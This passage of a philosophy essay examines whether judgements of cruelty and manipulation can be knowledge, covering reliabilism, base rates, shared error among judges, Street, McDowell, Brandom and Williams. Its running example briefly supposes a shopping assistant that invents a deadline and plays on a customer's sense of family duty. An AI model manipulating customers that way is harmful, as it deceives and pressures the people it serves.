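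The same thing can happen with judgments of manipulation, even without anything like the fake barns. Suppose that the reader has judged 10,000 messages from the retailer's website. Sellers from her own community wrote 9,000 of them, and the other 1,000 came from sellers in a community where mentioning the customer's family is a routine courtesy and sellers apply real pressure in ways she has never seen. In 100 of these 1,000 messages, the seller stated a deadline that she could check against the shop's records. Her hypothetical results are as follows.

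| Class of messages | Number | Right verdicts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own community | 9,000 | 8,550 | 95% |
| The other community | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| The whole website | 10,000 | 9,150 | 91.5% |
| The other community, with a deadline she could check | 100 | 97 | 97% |

One of those 100 messages contains an invented deadline, and she correctly calls it manipulative. Her verdict is reliable if we class it with her verdicts on messages from the website, not much better than chance if we class it with those on messages from the other community, and very reliable if we class it only with those on that community's checkable deadlines. Psychology might explain why she does well with deadlines, but it doesn't help us decide whether to measure her on all the messages she might have read that day or only on those from one group of sellers.

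In Brandom's view, the puzzle goes away because people who call someone reliable are endorsing an inference from "she believes it" to "it is so", and how good that inference is depends on what else they know. A manager who knows only that the message came from the website can rely on the reader. If he learns that it came from the other community, he should stop relying on her, and if he then learns that she checked a deadline, he can rely on her again. These are three different inferences, so they don't contradict one another.

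Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, replies that Brandom's argument does not refute theories on which an uninferred belief is knowledge if it tracks the truth, as measured by conditional probabilities. These are, roughly, the probability that the reader applies the label when it is true and the probability that she applies it when it is false. But she may be more likely to mislabel an innocent message from the other community than one from her own, so a defender of such a theory must still specify which probabilities count.

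Brandom admits that the barn example is exceptional. The difficulty is more common with words like "manipulative", because people often apply them to strangers whose customs they don't know.

### When manipulation is rare

How often a verdict of "manipulative" is right depends on more than the reader's skill. It also depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose that, within her own community, she catches 95 of every 100 manipulative messages and wrongly labels 5 of every 100 others. If *p* is the proportion of messages that are manipulative, then the proportion of her "manipulative" verdicts that are right is

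0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

If half the messages are manipulative, 95% of her "manipulative" verdicts are right. Now suppose the sellers are mostly honest and only 1 message in 100 is manipulative. Of 10,000 messages, 100 are manipulative, and she catches 95 of them. She also wrongly labels 495 of the other 9,900 "manipulative". Only 95 of her 590 "manipulative" verdicts are then right, or about 16%.

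Her overall accuracy is 95% in both cases, because she is right equally often about manipulative and innocent messages. But overall accuracy can mislead, because among the mostly honest sellers, a colleague who never called anything manipulative would be right 99% of the time.

This gives reliabilists another version of the generality problem. If the relevant process is judging whether a message is manipulative, the reader's process is reliable. If it is coming to believe that a message *is* manipulative, then among honest sellers it is usually wrong, and Goldman's rule would make even her true verdicts unjustified. That may seem unfair, since she has the same skill in either place, but denying Henry knowledge was unfair in the same way. Pushy but honest messages can fool her just as barn façades can fool him.

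### Checking without an answer key

All these figures depend on somebody knowing which messages really are manipulative. A trainer can confirm a sorted chick's sex by anatomy, and the pottery expert can use chemical tests. Neither check depends on the skill being tested.

The shop can check part of the reader's verdict this way, because its records show whether the offer really ended in ten minutes. But the records don't show whether playing on the customer's sense of duty to her family was unfair pressure or a fair reminder. To find that out, the shop would have to ask another good judge of manipulation, and would then need a way to know that he was one. Choosing a judge because his verdicts seem right would make the problem worse, since a manager with a skewed sense of manipulation would choose judges who shared it.

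William Alston called an argument *epistemically circular* if it supports the reliability of a source of belief with premises that one could have got only by relying on that source. Such an argument is not circular in the usual sense, because the conclusion isn't among the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows and has never checked it. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and so that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. The reader would make the same mistake if she went back over 500 of her verdicts, compared each with her own opinion of the message, and concluded that she had been right all 500 times.

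One diagnosis is that Roxanne's investigation could never have counted against the gauge. But it would go too far to require people to show that a source is reliable before they trust it. James Van Cleve argues that such a requirement leads to scepticism about almost everything. Alston thought that we can't show even sense perception to be reliable without relying on the senses. So circularity alone doesn't make verdicts of cruelty worse than verdicts of colour.

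The senses, however, give people many chances to find out that they are wrong. A stick in water looks bent but feels straight, and someone who misjudges the width of a ditch falls in. Verdicts of cruelty and manipulation have weaker checks. One is to see how people's lives go after they act on a judge's advice. The shop could ask customers some weeks later whether they regretted their purchases. If regret was much more common after messages that the reader had called manipulative, she would have evidence from outside her own sorting that she was tracking something. The evidence would not be conclusive, because a customer may never find out that the shop manipulated her, or may regret an honest sale.

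We can also check reliability by testing for consistency. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey posted on an online forum, describes research into whether moral judgements vary with factors that ought to make no difference. Suppose the reader sees 100 pairs of messages that differ only in the name of the shop, and in 20 pairs she calls one message manipulative and the other not. If the name is irrelevant, at least one verdict in each of those 20 pairs is wrong, so she has made at least 20 mistakes in 200 verdicts and is at most 90% accurate on them. We can work this out without knowing which messages were manipulative, though we have to judge that the name is irrelevant. The test can reveal unreliability but can't establish reliability, since someone who called every message innocent would pass it.

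### Agreement and accuracy

People usually test a verdict by asking someone else. Agreement is good evidence when the judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose two people each judge 80% of messages correctly, and one being wrong about a message makes the other no more or less likely to be wrong about it. They will both be right on 64% of the messages and both wrong on 4%. So they agree on 68%, and when they agree they are right 64 times out of 68, or about 94% of the time.

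The calculation no longer works if the judges learned the word from the same people and picked up the same mistakes. Suppose they work in a trade where appeals to family duty count as normal salesmanship. Of 1,000 messages, 300 are manipulative, and 150 of those work only by appealing to family duty. The judges have all learned to label these 150 "not manipulative" and to label the other 850 correctly. Each judge also gives the opposite of the learned answer on a random 2% of the messages.

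Two such judges will agree on about 96% of the messages. Each correctly judges about 833 of the 850 messages that the training handles well, but only about 3 of the other 150, and those by accident. That makes 836 out of 1,000, or about 84%. Worse, each misses about half of the manipulative messages.

A second group with the same 2% rate of random slips but no shared mistake would also agree on about 96% of the messages, but its members would be 98% accurate. Measuring agreement therefore couldn't distinguish the two groups. Adding more judges from the same trade to the first group and taking a majority vote wouldn't help either. The vote would remove nearly all the random slips, but the majority would still be wrong about the same 150 messages.

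An outsider who had learned the word elsewhere would disagree with the first group about appeals to family duty. The disagreement would show that somebody was mistaken, but not who. It would still be useful, because the group would otherwise have no reason to look at those messages again.

### A mistake that everyone might share

Outsiders can't reveal a mistake that they make as well. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives a reason to fear that some mistakes could be common to nearly everyone. Her target is realism about value, the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. The argument has this form:

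1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which evaluative judgements people make.
2. A realist may say that this influence had nothing to do with the independent truths. But then most of our evaluative judgements are probably off track.
3. Or she may say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths. But that is a scientific claim, and not a good one.
4. So realists can't give a satisfactory account of how the influence is related to the truths.

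In support of the first step, Street points to judgements that people make in very different cultures, such as that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, or that they should treat well those who have treated them well. Creatures who believed the opposite would have left few descendants. She thinks people inherited basic tendencies to feel that something calls for a certain response, rather than the judgements themselves. Chimpanzees seem to share some of these tendencies. Against the realist in the third step, she argues that the tendencies spread because they led to more offspring, and that this explanation doesn't require the resulting judgements to be true. She compares relying on these tendencies to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. She stresses that the evolutionary story is speculative and that her argument depends on its outline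 being correct.

"Cruel" is not among her examples, but the thought that an act's cruelty counts against it is a judgement about reasons, so her argument applies to that thought too. Perhaps selection made people quick to notice cruelty to relatives and neighbours but slow to notice cruelty to strangers and animals. If so, judges all over the world could agree closely and still miss the same cases, like the judges who pass appeals to family duty.

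Street concludes that evaluative truths depend on our attitudes, not that people know nothing about value. If she is right, the attitudes that evolution shaped also help to determine which evaluative claims are true, so it is no surprise that people can often get them right. On her view, someone who sorts acts as cruel may be reliable, but only about facts that depend on what people care about.

Realists have replied in several ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the claim that moral attitudes track moral facts against the three main objections to it. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, relies less on biology and considers what follows if a normative claim, such as the claim that pain is usually bad, is true and what follows if it is false. If it is true, selection pushed us towards a true belief by making us dislike pain and judge it to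 be bad, even though it didn't favour the belief *because* it was true. If the claim is false, people are badly wrong about value, and realists should accept that result. Either way, Skarsaune argues, Street's dilemma poses no new problem for realists.

This reply suits cruelty well, since many cruel acts are cruel because of the suffering they cause. If suffering is bad, people who evolved to notice and dislike it are better placed to recognise cruelty. Street expected realists to appeal to pain, and argues in the same essay that they can't account for its badness. Some of her critics answer that she defines realism too strictly. They think a realist can accept that the badness of pain depends on the sufferer's dislike of the sensation, as long as it doesn't depend on anyone's judging that pain is bad.

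Skarsaune's reply doesn't settle which of the two cases we are in. To decide whether pain is bad, we have to rely on the kind of judgement that Street called into question, which is epistemically circular again. A reliabilist can accept this more easily than most. If pain is bad and the sorter's verdicts respond to it dependably, then some of those verdicts can be knowledge, even if no one could show that they are without relying on more verdicts of the same kind.

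## The answer that only someone who shares the outlook can see them: McDowell

For a reliabilist, the man who sorts cruel from kind acts can know which are cruel without understanding why anyone minds cruelty, as long as he is usually right. John McDowell doubts that he could usually be right without that understanding. McDowell thinks there are facts about which acts are cruel, but that people can see them only if their upbringing has given them a grasp of the concerns behind the word.

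### What a kind person notices

McDowell's essay "Virtue and Reason" (1979) starts from people who are reliably kind. A kind person acts as she does because the situation requires it, so she must be aware that it does. A lioness reliably defends her cubs too, but she acts on instinct, so McDowell thinks we call her courageous only in a loose sense. He describes the kind person's sensitivity to what situations require as "a sort of perceptual capacity", and because it is reliable, he counts what she learns through it as knowledge.

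A kind person must be sensitive to more than other people's feelings. A teacher who cared only about sparing feelings would raise the mark of any student who cried. To see what kindness requires of her, she must also notice that this would be unfair to the other students. McDowell infers that nobody can fully have one virtue without having the others.

McDowell denies that two people could see a situation in exactly the same way and differ only in that one has the right desires and acts. Suppose two women on their way to a party hear that a friend's marriage has just ended. One goes to the friend and the other goes to the party. On his view, the first woman saw the friend's distress as what mattered and didn't even weigh the party against it. The second knew about the distress, but her wish to go to the party clouded her view of its importance. Many people say that they saw perfectly well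 what they ought to do and failed to do it, and they will find this hard to accept. But McDowell needs the claim, because if the women differed only in their desires, a critic could say that people who call an act cruel also differ from everyone else only in what they want.

Following Aristotle, McDowell thinks that no set of rules could capture what a kind person knows, because any rule would sooner or later give the wrong answer. She learned it from people who praised and corrected her, until she could notice for herself what they had been pointing out. McDowell doesn't consider this mysterious. In a 1999 lecture, published in *Reason and Nature* (Willaschek 2000), he calls the abilities that people gain with a language a "second nature". These abilities are part of nature, although we understand their use by finding a person's reasons rather than by finding laws, as in physics.

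### Colours and values

J. L. Mackie had argued that ordinary moral judgements are all false because the world contains no values. McDowell answered him in "Values and Secondary Qualities" (1985) with a comparison to colour. To understand what it is for a tomato to be red, we have to know what it is for something to look red. Philosophers call such properties *secondary qualities*. Weight is different, since we can understand what it is for a tomato to weigh 100 grams without knowing how heavy it feels.

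Redness is therefore subjective in the sense that we can't explain what it is without mentioning experience. But a tomato in a closed fridge is still red, and someone who takes it for blue is wrong. McDowell thinks Mackie failed to keep these points apart. Likewise, perhaps nobody could understand cruelty without knowing what it is to be appalled, but an act's cruelty could still be there for people to notice or overlook.

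McDowell points out a limit to the comparison. A red thing is disposed to *cause* a certain experience in people with normal sight, whereas a cruel act *merits* horror, whether or not it causes any. He gives the example of danger: people fear what they take to be dangerous, but not everything that frightens them merits fear. So he isn't claiming that an act is cruel whenever most people would recoil from it, or that people have a sense organ for cruelty. If everyone came to enjoy seeing dogs kicked, he could say that they no longer responded in the way such acts merit. Brandom's account left open whether kicking a dog would be cruel in such a community.

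But we have to make another evaluative judgement to find out whether an act merits horror. McDowell accepts this circularity, since he doesn't aim to explain values to someone who has none. So we can't use the comparison to settle a dispute with a salesman who thinks that playing on a customer's sense of duty merits only indifference.

McDowell's view also bears on Street's evolutionary argument. Someone might explain people's horror at certain acts in terms of nerves and natural selection, without mentioning cruelty. McDowell thinks this wouldn't show that cruelty is unreal. He asks instead whether a person trying to make sense of her own horror can consistently deny that anything merits it. Street could reply that she doesn't deny that some things merit horror, and only asks why the responses evolution produced should match the merited ones. She has no disagreement with McDowell if what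 merits horror ultimately depends on what people care about, but otherwise he faces the same dilemma as other realists.

McDowell is more comfortable than Brandom with the idea that normative claims describe something. Sellars contrasted calling a state knowledge with describing it empirically. McDowell finds this wording unfortunate, because Sellars never denied that there are facts about what people know, and it would be awkward to say that stating a fact isn't describing.

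### The outsider

The comparison with colour shows at most that cruelty could be a real property that we can understand only through our responses. McDowell argues in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) against disentangling, which is Hare's separation of a thick word into a description and an added prescription.

Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, illustrates disentangling with an imaginary tribe that Allan Gibbard invented, the Kumi. When one of them kills a member of another group in the face of danger, the Kumi call the act "gopa", and then they glory in it. A visitor who is baffled by the glorying could still learn to predict what they will call gopa, because he only has to check who died and whether there was danger. If "cruel" worked in the same way, an outsider could learn it as the visitor learns "gopa". McDowell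 denies that he could, and the argument runs:

1. If a description alone fixed the extension of "cruel", an outsider could learn which new acts people would call cruel without any grasp of why they object to such acts.
2. No such outsider could learn this.
3. So no description alone fixes the extension of "cruel".

McDowell's outsider disagrees with the insiders and hasn't even begun to make sense of their attitude. So the argument shows at most that a competent judge has to *understand* the concerns behind the word. A con artist may understand very well why people mind manipulation without minding it himself.

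Suppose such an outsider studies 500 of the retailer's messages with the reader's labels attached. He notices that those labelled "manipulative" either state a false deadline or mention the customer's family. Then he sees a message in which a pharmacy reminds a woman who hasn't collected her insulin that her children depend on her. His description fits the message, but most people wouldn't call it manipulative. He can make an exception for medicines, but then he will excuse a company that uses the same words to sell useless vitamins. Someone who understood why people object to manipulation could judge both cases correctly without a new rule.

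Croom's examples concern courage. Suppose "courageous" just means showing strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who slaps crying babies in a hospital so that he can read in peace may show both, but he isn't courageous. Croom concludes that it takes an evaluative outlook to see which acts count as courageous. He adds that requiring an "appropriate" amount of determination doesn't help, because deciding what is appropriate is already evaluating.

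This example is weak support for such a general conclusion. The man runs no risk, and once we add risk to the description it excludes him without evaluating anything. To establish the second premise, McDowell's defenders would have to show that no series of such improvements could ever be good enough. He presents the premise as plausible, not as the result of an experiment. (A machine trained on insiders' verdicts might provide a test, if it counts as an outsider.)

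The first premise is also open to question. People used the word "water" for thousands of years before anyone knew that it applied to H2O. Similarly, some description might fit all and only the cruel acts yet be too complicated for an outsider to discover. The argument therefore works only against descriptions that an outsider could grasp and use.

The argument also doesn't rule out one way of dividing thick concepts, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Someone might hold that "cruel" means, roughly, "causing suffering in a way that is morally bad", and that moral badness is itself a property. The evaluative part would then help to fix the extension, so we should expect an outsider who ignores it to go wrong. The argument therefore counts against people like Hare, who divide thick concepts and think the descriptive part alone fixes the extension, but it doesn't show that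 thick concepts are indivisible.

### Whether cruel acts have a shape

One explanation of the outsider's failure is *shapelessness*, the claim that the cases under a thick concept have nothing in common that we can state in non-evaluative terms. Margaret Little's examples make this claim plausible for "cruel", since forgetting to invite someone to a party can be cruel and a doctor's painful spinal tap isn't.

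Suppose the outsider proposes that cruel acts are those that cause pain. That definition wrongly includes the spinal tap. If he limits it to pain that does the sufferer no good, it still wrongly includes winning a race that a rival had longed to win. If he requires an intention to hurt, it wrongly excludes the forgotten invitation. He could say that a cruel person shows too little regard for the pain she causes. That fits all the cases, but "too little" means less than she ought to show.

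Shapelessness is compatible with the usual assumption that two acts can't differ in cruelty without differing in some other way too. If the assumption is right, a complete list of possible cruel acts, each described in full non-evaluative detail, would cover exactly the acts that "cruel" applies to. But McDowell pointed out in 1981 that the items on such a list need not form a kind that anyone could recognise from the non-evaluative details, in which case nobody could learn the word from the list.

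Simon Blackburn, who replied to McDowell in the same volume, was willing to grant shapelessness but denied that it supports the view that people perceive values. For example, funny things may have nothing in common except that they amuse people, and someone with no sense of humour would be bad at predicting what will get a laugh. It doesn't follow that amusement is the perception of a property. Likewise, people who call acts cruel may be sorting them by their own attitude towards them. A non-cognitivist who says this gives up Hare's idea that a description fixes the extension of "cruel", but can still deny that anyone perceives cruelty.

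McDowell answered in "Projection and Truth in Ethics" (1987) that Blackburn has to say which response people are sorting by. When they sort things as funny, it can't be laughter, since people also laugh from embarrassment. If it is amusement, McDowell doubts that we can say what amusement is without the idea of finding something funny. The same would hold for horror at cruelty. If he is right, neither the response nor the property comes first in explanation, and Blackburn can't explain the property away by starting from the response. But Blackburn might still identify the response by what it leads people to do, such as protest or step in.

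Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith deny shapelessness itself. In "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000), they start from the fact that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples. A child may hear her parents call fifty acts cruel and then apply the word correctly to a fifty-first. If the fifty had nothing in common, she could only guess, as with a coin toss, so there must be a pattern. And since acts differ in cruelty only when they differ in other ways, they conclude that the pattern is in the non-evaluative features, however complicated it may be.

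Defenders of shapelessness can agree that the child picks up a pattern and say that it appears only in evaluative terms. Coins, shells and entries in a bank's records share no physical feature that makes them money, but someone who understands buying and selling can recognise a kind of money she has never seen. In the same way, the child may extend "cruel" to new acts because she has learned what is wrong with the old ones, which would explain how people can learn a shapeless word. However, the example of money also supports the other side, because we can explain what money does without evaluating it. A pattern that nobody could find by physics may therefore still be non-evaluative.

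The child's brain is also finite, and some physical process in it leads from what she sees and hears to her verdicts. A defender may reply that an account of this process would describe the child, not what cruel acts have in common. That seems right, but it leaves a more modest version of shapelessness. The pattern may exist in non-evaluative terms, but people may be unable to state it or use it as a guide.

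McDowell takes a further reply from Wittgenstein. A pupil is told to keep adding 2. When he reaches 1000, he continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is going on as before. We are sure he is wrong, but he could misunderstand any explanation we give him in the same way. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, our confidence that we are going on in the same way rests on reactions we share with other people, so we shouldn't demand that "cruel" follow a pattern visible from outside all such reactions. Croom thinks McDowell's critics have largely failed to appreciate this step. But a person can describe the pattern in 2, 4, 6 and 8 without caring about anything in particular. Even if Wittgenstein is right about addition, McDowell needs some other reason to think cruelty can't be described that way.

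Väyrynen summarises his objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and it doesn't depend on finding a pattern. It may be impossible to say what the pains of all sentient creatures have in common without using the concept *pain*, but he doesn't take this to show that "pain" is evaluative. So even if we can't say what cruel acts have in common without using "cruel", it doesn't follow that "cruel" is evaluative.

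He suggests that something similar explains the outsider's difficulty. How painful an experience is depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts, and people combine these differently in different conversations. Whether an act is courageous may depend similarly on how much the agent could lose and how much good she could do. An outsider who has only a rough paraphrase of such a word might fail to predict how insiders will apply it, whether or not the word is evaluative.

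Väyrynen's point about combining several factors also applies to words like "large", since a city can be large in area or in population. Objecting that pain is a badly chosen example, because pain is bad if anything is, therefore doesn't answer the point. A more promising answer appeals to how people settle disagreements. If someone thinks that the doctor was cruel, we tell him that the patient needed the procedure, which is a reason that justifies causing the pain. People who disagree about whether a headache is painful don't settle it by asking what would justify the pain. This suggests that people sort cruel acts from others partly by evaluating them, but the evidence comes from such disagreements, not from shapelessness.

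### Seeing and responding blindly

Even if nobody could sort acts by cruelty without understanding the point of doing so, it might still be wrong to say that people *see* that acts are cruel. McDowell has a demanding view of what seeing involves. In the 1999 lecture, he argues that an experience can justify a judgement only if it already has the kind of content a judgement has. When someone sees that a man is kicking a dog, her experience presents him as kicking it, and she accepts this when she judges that he is. If her experience were only an effect on her nerves, it could cause her judgement but couldn't justify it.

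This is why he separates perception from the sorting of chicks. Čukljević's *McDowell and Brandom on Observational Knowledge* (2021) describes what McDowell says about the chicken sexers in his responses to Brandom, in *Reading McDowell* (2002) and "Brandom on Observation" (2010). In the version of the example they discuss, the sexers don't know that they are reliable. Nothing in their experience shows them that a chick is male, so when they say "male" they are reacting blindly. Sorting human babies would probably be different, because they could see the babies' sex.

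Čukljević finds two objections here. The first is about justification. Brandom counts knowledge as non-inferential if the person didn't reach it by reasoning, but McDowell counts it as inferential if we have to appeal to an inference to justify the belief. To show that the sexer knows that the chick is male, we have to argue from his reliability, so on McDowell's view his knowledge is inferential even though he made no inference. The second objection is that the sexer's words have no empirical content, because nothing he experiences makes it reasonable for him to say one thing rather than the other, and so he has no genuine belief about the chick at all.

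The two objections are hard to combine, since a person can't know what he doesn't believe. Čukljević thinks McDowell should rely on the second. But the second objection seems too strong if the sexer understands the word "male" and concludes that the chick will never lay eggs, because he then seems to have a belief, even if he can't say how he got it.

Brandom replied to the first objection in 2010 that how a person came by a belief can matter to its justification without serving as a premise. Someone who says "I saw it" or "I remember it" is indicating how she formed the belief. But he also thinks the disagreement is largely verbal. We can distinguish two cases of observational knowledge, depending on whether the observer can cite her reliability. Or, like McDowell, we can distinguish two kinds of inferential knowledge, one reached by reasoning and the other by a trained response. Brandom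 has remarked that "experience" is not one of his words, and he doesn't think he needs it to explain why an observer is entitled to her report.

The case of Henry and the barn façades gives Čukljević some support. McDowell holds that when something appears to be so, either it merely appears so or the perceiver perceives the fact itself. Henry is looking at a real barn in good light, so he would seem to perceive the fact itself, yet most philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn. McDowell could explain this by saying that Henry is unreliable in that county. But then, as Čukljević argues, reliability provides the justification and it isn't clear what experience adds. The same goes for a reader who sees a manipulative message among hundreds of pushy but honest ones that she can't tell from it.

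Čukljević discusses chicks, so we have to work out the contrast for "manipulative" ourselves. Imagine two readers whose labels agree on every message. The first calls the message manipulative because she sees that the assistant invented the deadline and played on the customer's sense of duty. The second feels an urge to say "manipulative" and has learned that his urges are usually right. If both discover that the customer had asked the shop to remind her of her family whenever she hesitated, the first can ask whether the appeal was still unfair, while the second can only wait to see whether his urge goes away.

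McDowell draws a related contrast between people and animals without language. An animal that flees from danger responds to something that is in fact a reason to flee. But it can't ask whether it should be inclined to flee, so it doesn't respond to the reason *as* a reason. The first reader can ask whether she should be moved by the appeal to guilt, and McDowell can say that she perceives what is wrong with the message. Brandom can describe her equally well, because asking whether something is a good reason is part of the game of giving and asking for reasons. He would say that the second reader has less to say in that game, not that the second reader lacks a special kind of experience.

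Some philosophers think the two sides are describing one thing from different positions. Simonelli (2020), in *The Normative/Agentive Correspondence*, says that Brandom takes the position of someone tracking what *other* people are committed and entitled to, while McDowell takes that of the person judging. Simonelli proposes that the content of an experience consists of the judgements it enables a person to make and those it rationally compels her to make. These correspond, respectively, to the claims an onlooker would treat her as entitled to and committed to. If he is right, the first reader's sense that she can't help judging the message manipulative is how she experiences a commitment that Brandom would attribute to her. But an onlooker who doubts that there are facts about manipulation could still say that she is mistaken about what her experience compels.

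Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, is less conciliatory. He argues that if having a concept requires mastering a word, McDowell can't explain how concepts operate in experience, and Brandom is left with two kinds of human awareness that can't contribute anything to each other. Temple would drop this requirement. A child who can't yet use the word "cruel" might then already have a concept that shapes how she sees a man kicking a dog.

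McDowell has since changed his account in a way that matters for the shopping assistant. He used to hold that whatever a person knows by perception must be part of the content of her experience, but he gives this up in "Avoiding the Myth of the Given" (2008). He now thinks someone can know at a glance that a bird is a cardinal if her experience makes the bird visible to her and she can recognise cardinals. *McDowell's New Conceptualism* argues that this change is incompatible with his main argument that experience is conceptual.

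The newer account fits the reader's case better than the older one. She is looking at text on a screen, and it is odd to say that her visual experience presents it as manipulative. It is more natural to say that she sees the words and, knowing about the offer, recognises what the assistant is doing. But the chicken sexer also sees the chick clearly and can sort it correctly, so McDowell has to say what the reader's recognition has that the sexer's lacks. The best candidate is her understanding of what counts against the message, and Brandom requires something very like that of anyone who uses the word "manipulative".

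## The answer that the knowledge belongs to a way of life: Williams

Williams agrees with McDowell that nobody wholly outside a community's concerns could follow its thick concepts, but complains that McDowell ignores conflicts between cultures and says nothing about how outlooks change over time. People have sorted one another under very different concepts, and someone can understand one of these thoroughly without wanting to use it. A historian may know exactly whom the Victorians would have called chaste and never call anyone chaste herself. In chapter 8 of *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams asks whether people who use such a concept have knowledge, and whether someone like the historian can say that they do.

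### The interest behind a concept

On Hare's account, the descriptive part of a thick concept makes it world-guided and the added prescription makes it action-guiding. Williams criticises both claims. Seeing that you have a reason to visit a sick friend isn't giving yourself an order. And a description may not be enough to show people how to apply the concept to new cases, because how they extend it depends on what interested them in earlier cases.

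This suggests that a single interest can both lead people to notice certain conduct and make that conduct matter to what they do next, as when the people of a village want to keep sex within marriage. Pryor (2009) develops the idea in *Thick concepts, reflection, and the loss of ethical knowledge*. He argues that a group picks out a characteristic for special attention because encouraging or discouraging it serves interests the group already has. On his account, people who use the concept know that the facts which make it apply also give them certain reasons, though other reasons may outweigh these. If he is right, they know something normative.

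### A society that doesn't reflect

Williams imagines a *hypertraditional* society, whose members all use the same thick concepts and hardly ever reflect on them. He admits that the case is artificial, since many real traditional societies contain some questioning and criticism, but it lets him consider the use of a concept apart from doubts about it.

Suppose the village is such a society. An elder hears that a girl called Mara spent a night away from home, and says that she has been unchaste. When he learns that she was nursing her aunt, he takes it back. He plainly believes what he says, and he changes his mind when the facts turn out to be different. So if his judgements can be true at all, they can be knowledge, and the remaining question is whether they can be true.

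### What the observer can say

An anthropologist has lived in the village for years. She can predict what the elder will call chaste, and she can join in when the villagers argue about a hard case. To do this, she has to grasp imaginatively why they care about chastity, but she doesn't care about it herself and never uses the word in her own voice. When the elder says "Mara is chaste", can she say that his statement is true? Williams considers an argument that she can't:

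1. If the elder's statement is true, the anthropologist can correctly say so.
2. Nobody can correctly say that a statement is true unless she could also say something equivalent to it herself.
3. The anthropologist can't say that Mara is chaste, or anything equivalent, because "chaste" isn't one of her concepts.
4. So the elder's statement isn't true.

Williams denies that the second premise follows from the *disquotation principle*, according to which "Mara is chaste" is true if and only if Mara is chaste. He gives an example from school slang. The pupils call one of their buildings "Weeds", and everyone accepts that only members of the school may use the name. An outsider who says "Robertson is at Weeds" breaks the rule. But he can report that Smith, a member of the school, said so, and add that what Smith said is true. The outsider can therefore recognize that a statement is true without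 being entitled to make it himself.

The example refutes the premise only if we read "something equivalent" strictly, because the outsider can always point to the building and say that Robertson is in there. Williams acknowledges that the anthropologist has no such alternative, since she has no word of her own that picks out just what "chaste" does and is independent of the villagers' concerns. She can say "what they call chaste", which shows that she understands the word, but she is then borrowing their concept.

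A. W. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, considers the slang a poor analogy for this reason and suggests tense instead. In 1960, people who thought "No one has ever walked on the moon" knew that it was so. We can see that they knew it, but the same judgement would be false if we made it now, from our later point in time. We can say that no one had walked on the moon before 1969, but that isn't what they knew, since they need not have had any thought about 1969. Similarly, the anthropologist may see that the elder has knowledge from an ethical point of view she doesn't share. Moore (2024) returns to this idea in *More on Williams on Ethical Knowledge and Reflection* to defend Williams against the charge of incoherence.

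Moore admits that the comparison is imperfect. Today we can still utter the old sentence about the moon and say something false, but someone who has no use for "chaste" can't sincerely make even a false judgement with it. Some philosophers would also say that we still know what people knew in 1960 and merely express it differently. Even so, the example makes it easier to accept that a person could recognise knowledge she isn't in a position to share.

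### When the observer disagrees

The anthropologist might object more strongly that the elder's judgements are false. Suppose he also says that a neighbour's spell killed a cow. She can deny this, however carefully he has applied the local tests for spells, because his claim is about what caused the cow's death. Williams accepts that nobody has knowledge of this kind about magic. If "Mara was unchaste" implies that it is right to shun her, the anthropologist may think that this judgement is false too.

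For Williams, whether it does imply this depends on how we understand the villagers' practice. On an *objectivist* model, they are trying to find out the truth about values, as other people are. Their judgements then have general implications that they have never considered, much as an early remark about the stars has implications that later astronomy can contradict. Since some of those implications would probably not survive reflection, the villagers probably lack knowledge. On a *nonobjectivist* model, their judgements are part of the way they have come to live. They have never asked whether it is right to judge girls by their chastity, and their judgements don't imply an answer. On this model, when they apply the word carefully, they can know that Mara is chaste.

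Surprisingly, then, the villagers have a better claim to ethical knowledge if they are not searching for objective ethical truth. On the model in which they are searching for it, their judgements imply more and so can be false in more ways.

It is harder to see how the judgement can guide action if it implies so little. The elder takes Mara's conduct as a reason to shun her, and the anthropologist thinks it is no reason at all. Williams's general view of reasons may help. As Moore summarises it, nobody has a reason to do anything unless the reason is grounded in some motivation, such as a desire or commitment. The elder cares about chastity, so he may have a reason the anthropologist lacks, and she can accept this without contradicting him.

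But this reply also limits what the elder knows. The fact that Mara was unchaste bears on what people with certain concerns have reason to do, but it may give nobody else any reason. Some philosophers will count such a fact as normative, and others will call it a fact about the villagers. Williams rejects the idea that ethical words really mean "right for us" or "wrong for us". When the elder says that Mara was unchaste, he is talking about her and not about his own society, even if only people in such a society could have a use for saying it.

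### Why science is different

Williams prefers the nonobjectivist model because he thinks the best explanation of agreement would differ between science and ethics. Scientists might come to agree because they had been guided by how things are. Williams thinks we can't coherently hope for the same explanation of agreement in ethics, at least on very general ethical questions. He doesn't rest this contrast on how much people disagree, and he allows that human beings might one day converge on a single ethical outlook.

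Richard Rorty and others had objected that "how things are" explains nothing. If we describe the world with our current beliefs, we only repeat those beliefs, and if we set them all aside, we have nothing left to describe. Williams replies that we can set aside some of these beliefs and keep others. We keep those that depend least on our own senses and circumstances and that investigators very unlike us could also reach. He calls the result the *absolute conception* of the world. It should help to explain how we could arrive at it and why the world appears as it does to creatures like us.

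The concept of green would not appear in the absolute conception, because creatures with different eyes might lack it. But people know that grass is green. Williams therefore doesn't require knowledge to be part of the absolute conception, and the elder's knowledge need not be scientific to be knowledge.

It differs from knowledge of colours, though, in how it stands up to explanation. Once we learn how eyes and light work, we understand why colour vision helps us find our way around the physical world, so the explanation also justifies our continued trust in it. A social scientist who explains why the villagers care about chastity may show that the concept helps them find their way around their social world. But people can live in many social worlds, and someone who reflects on chastity wants to know whether this is a good one to live in. Answering that question requires further ethical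 judgements, which the scientist's explanation doesn't supply.

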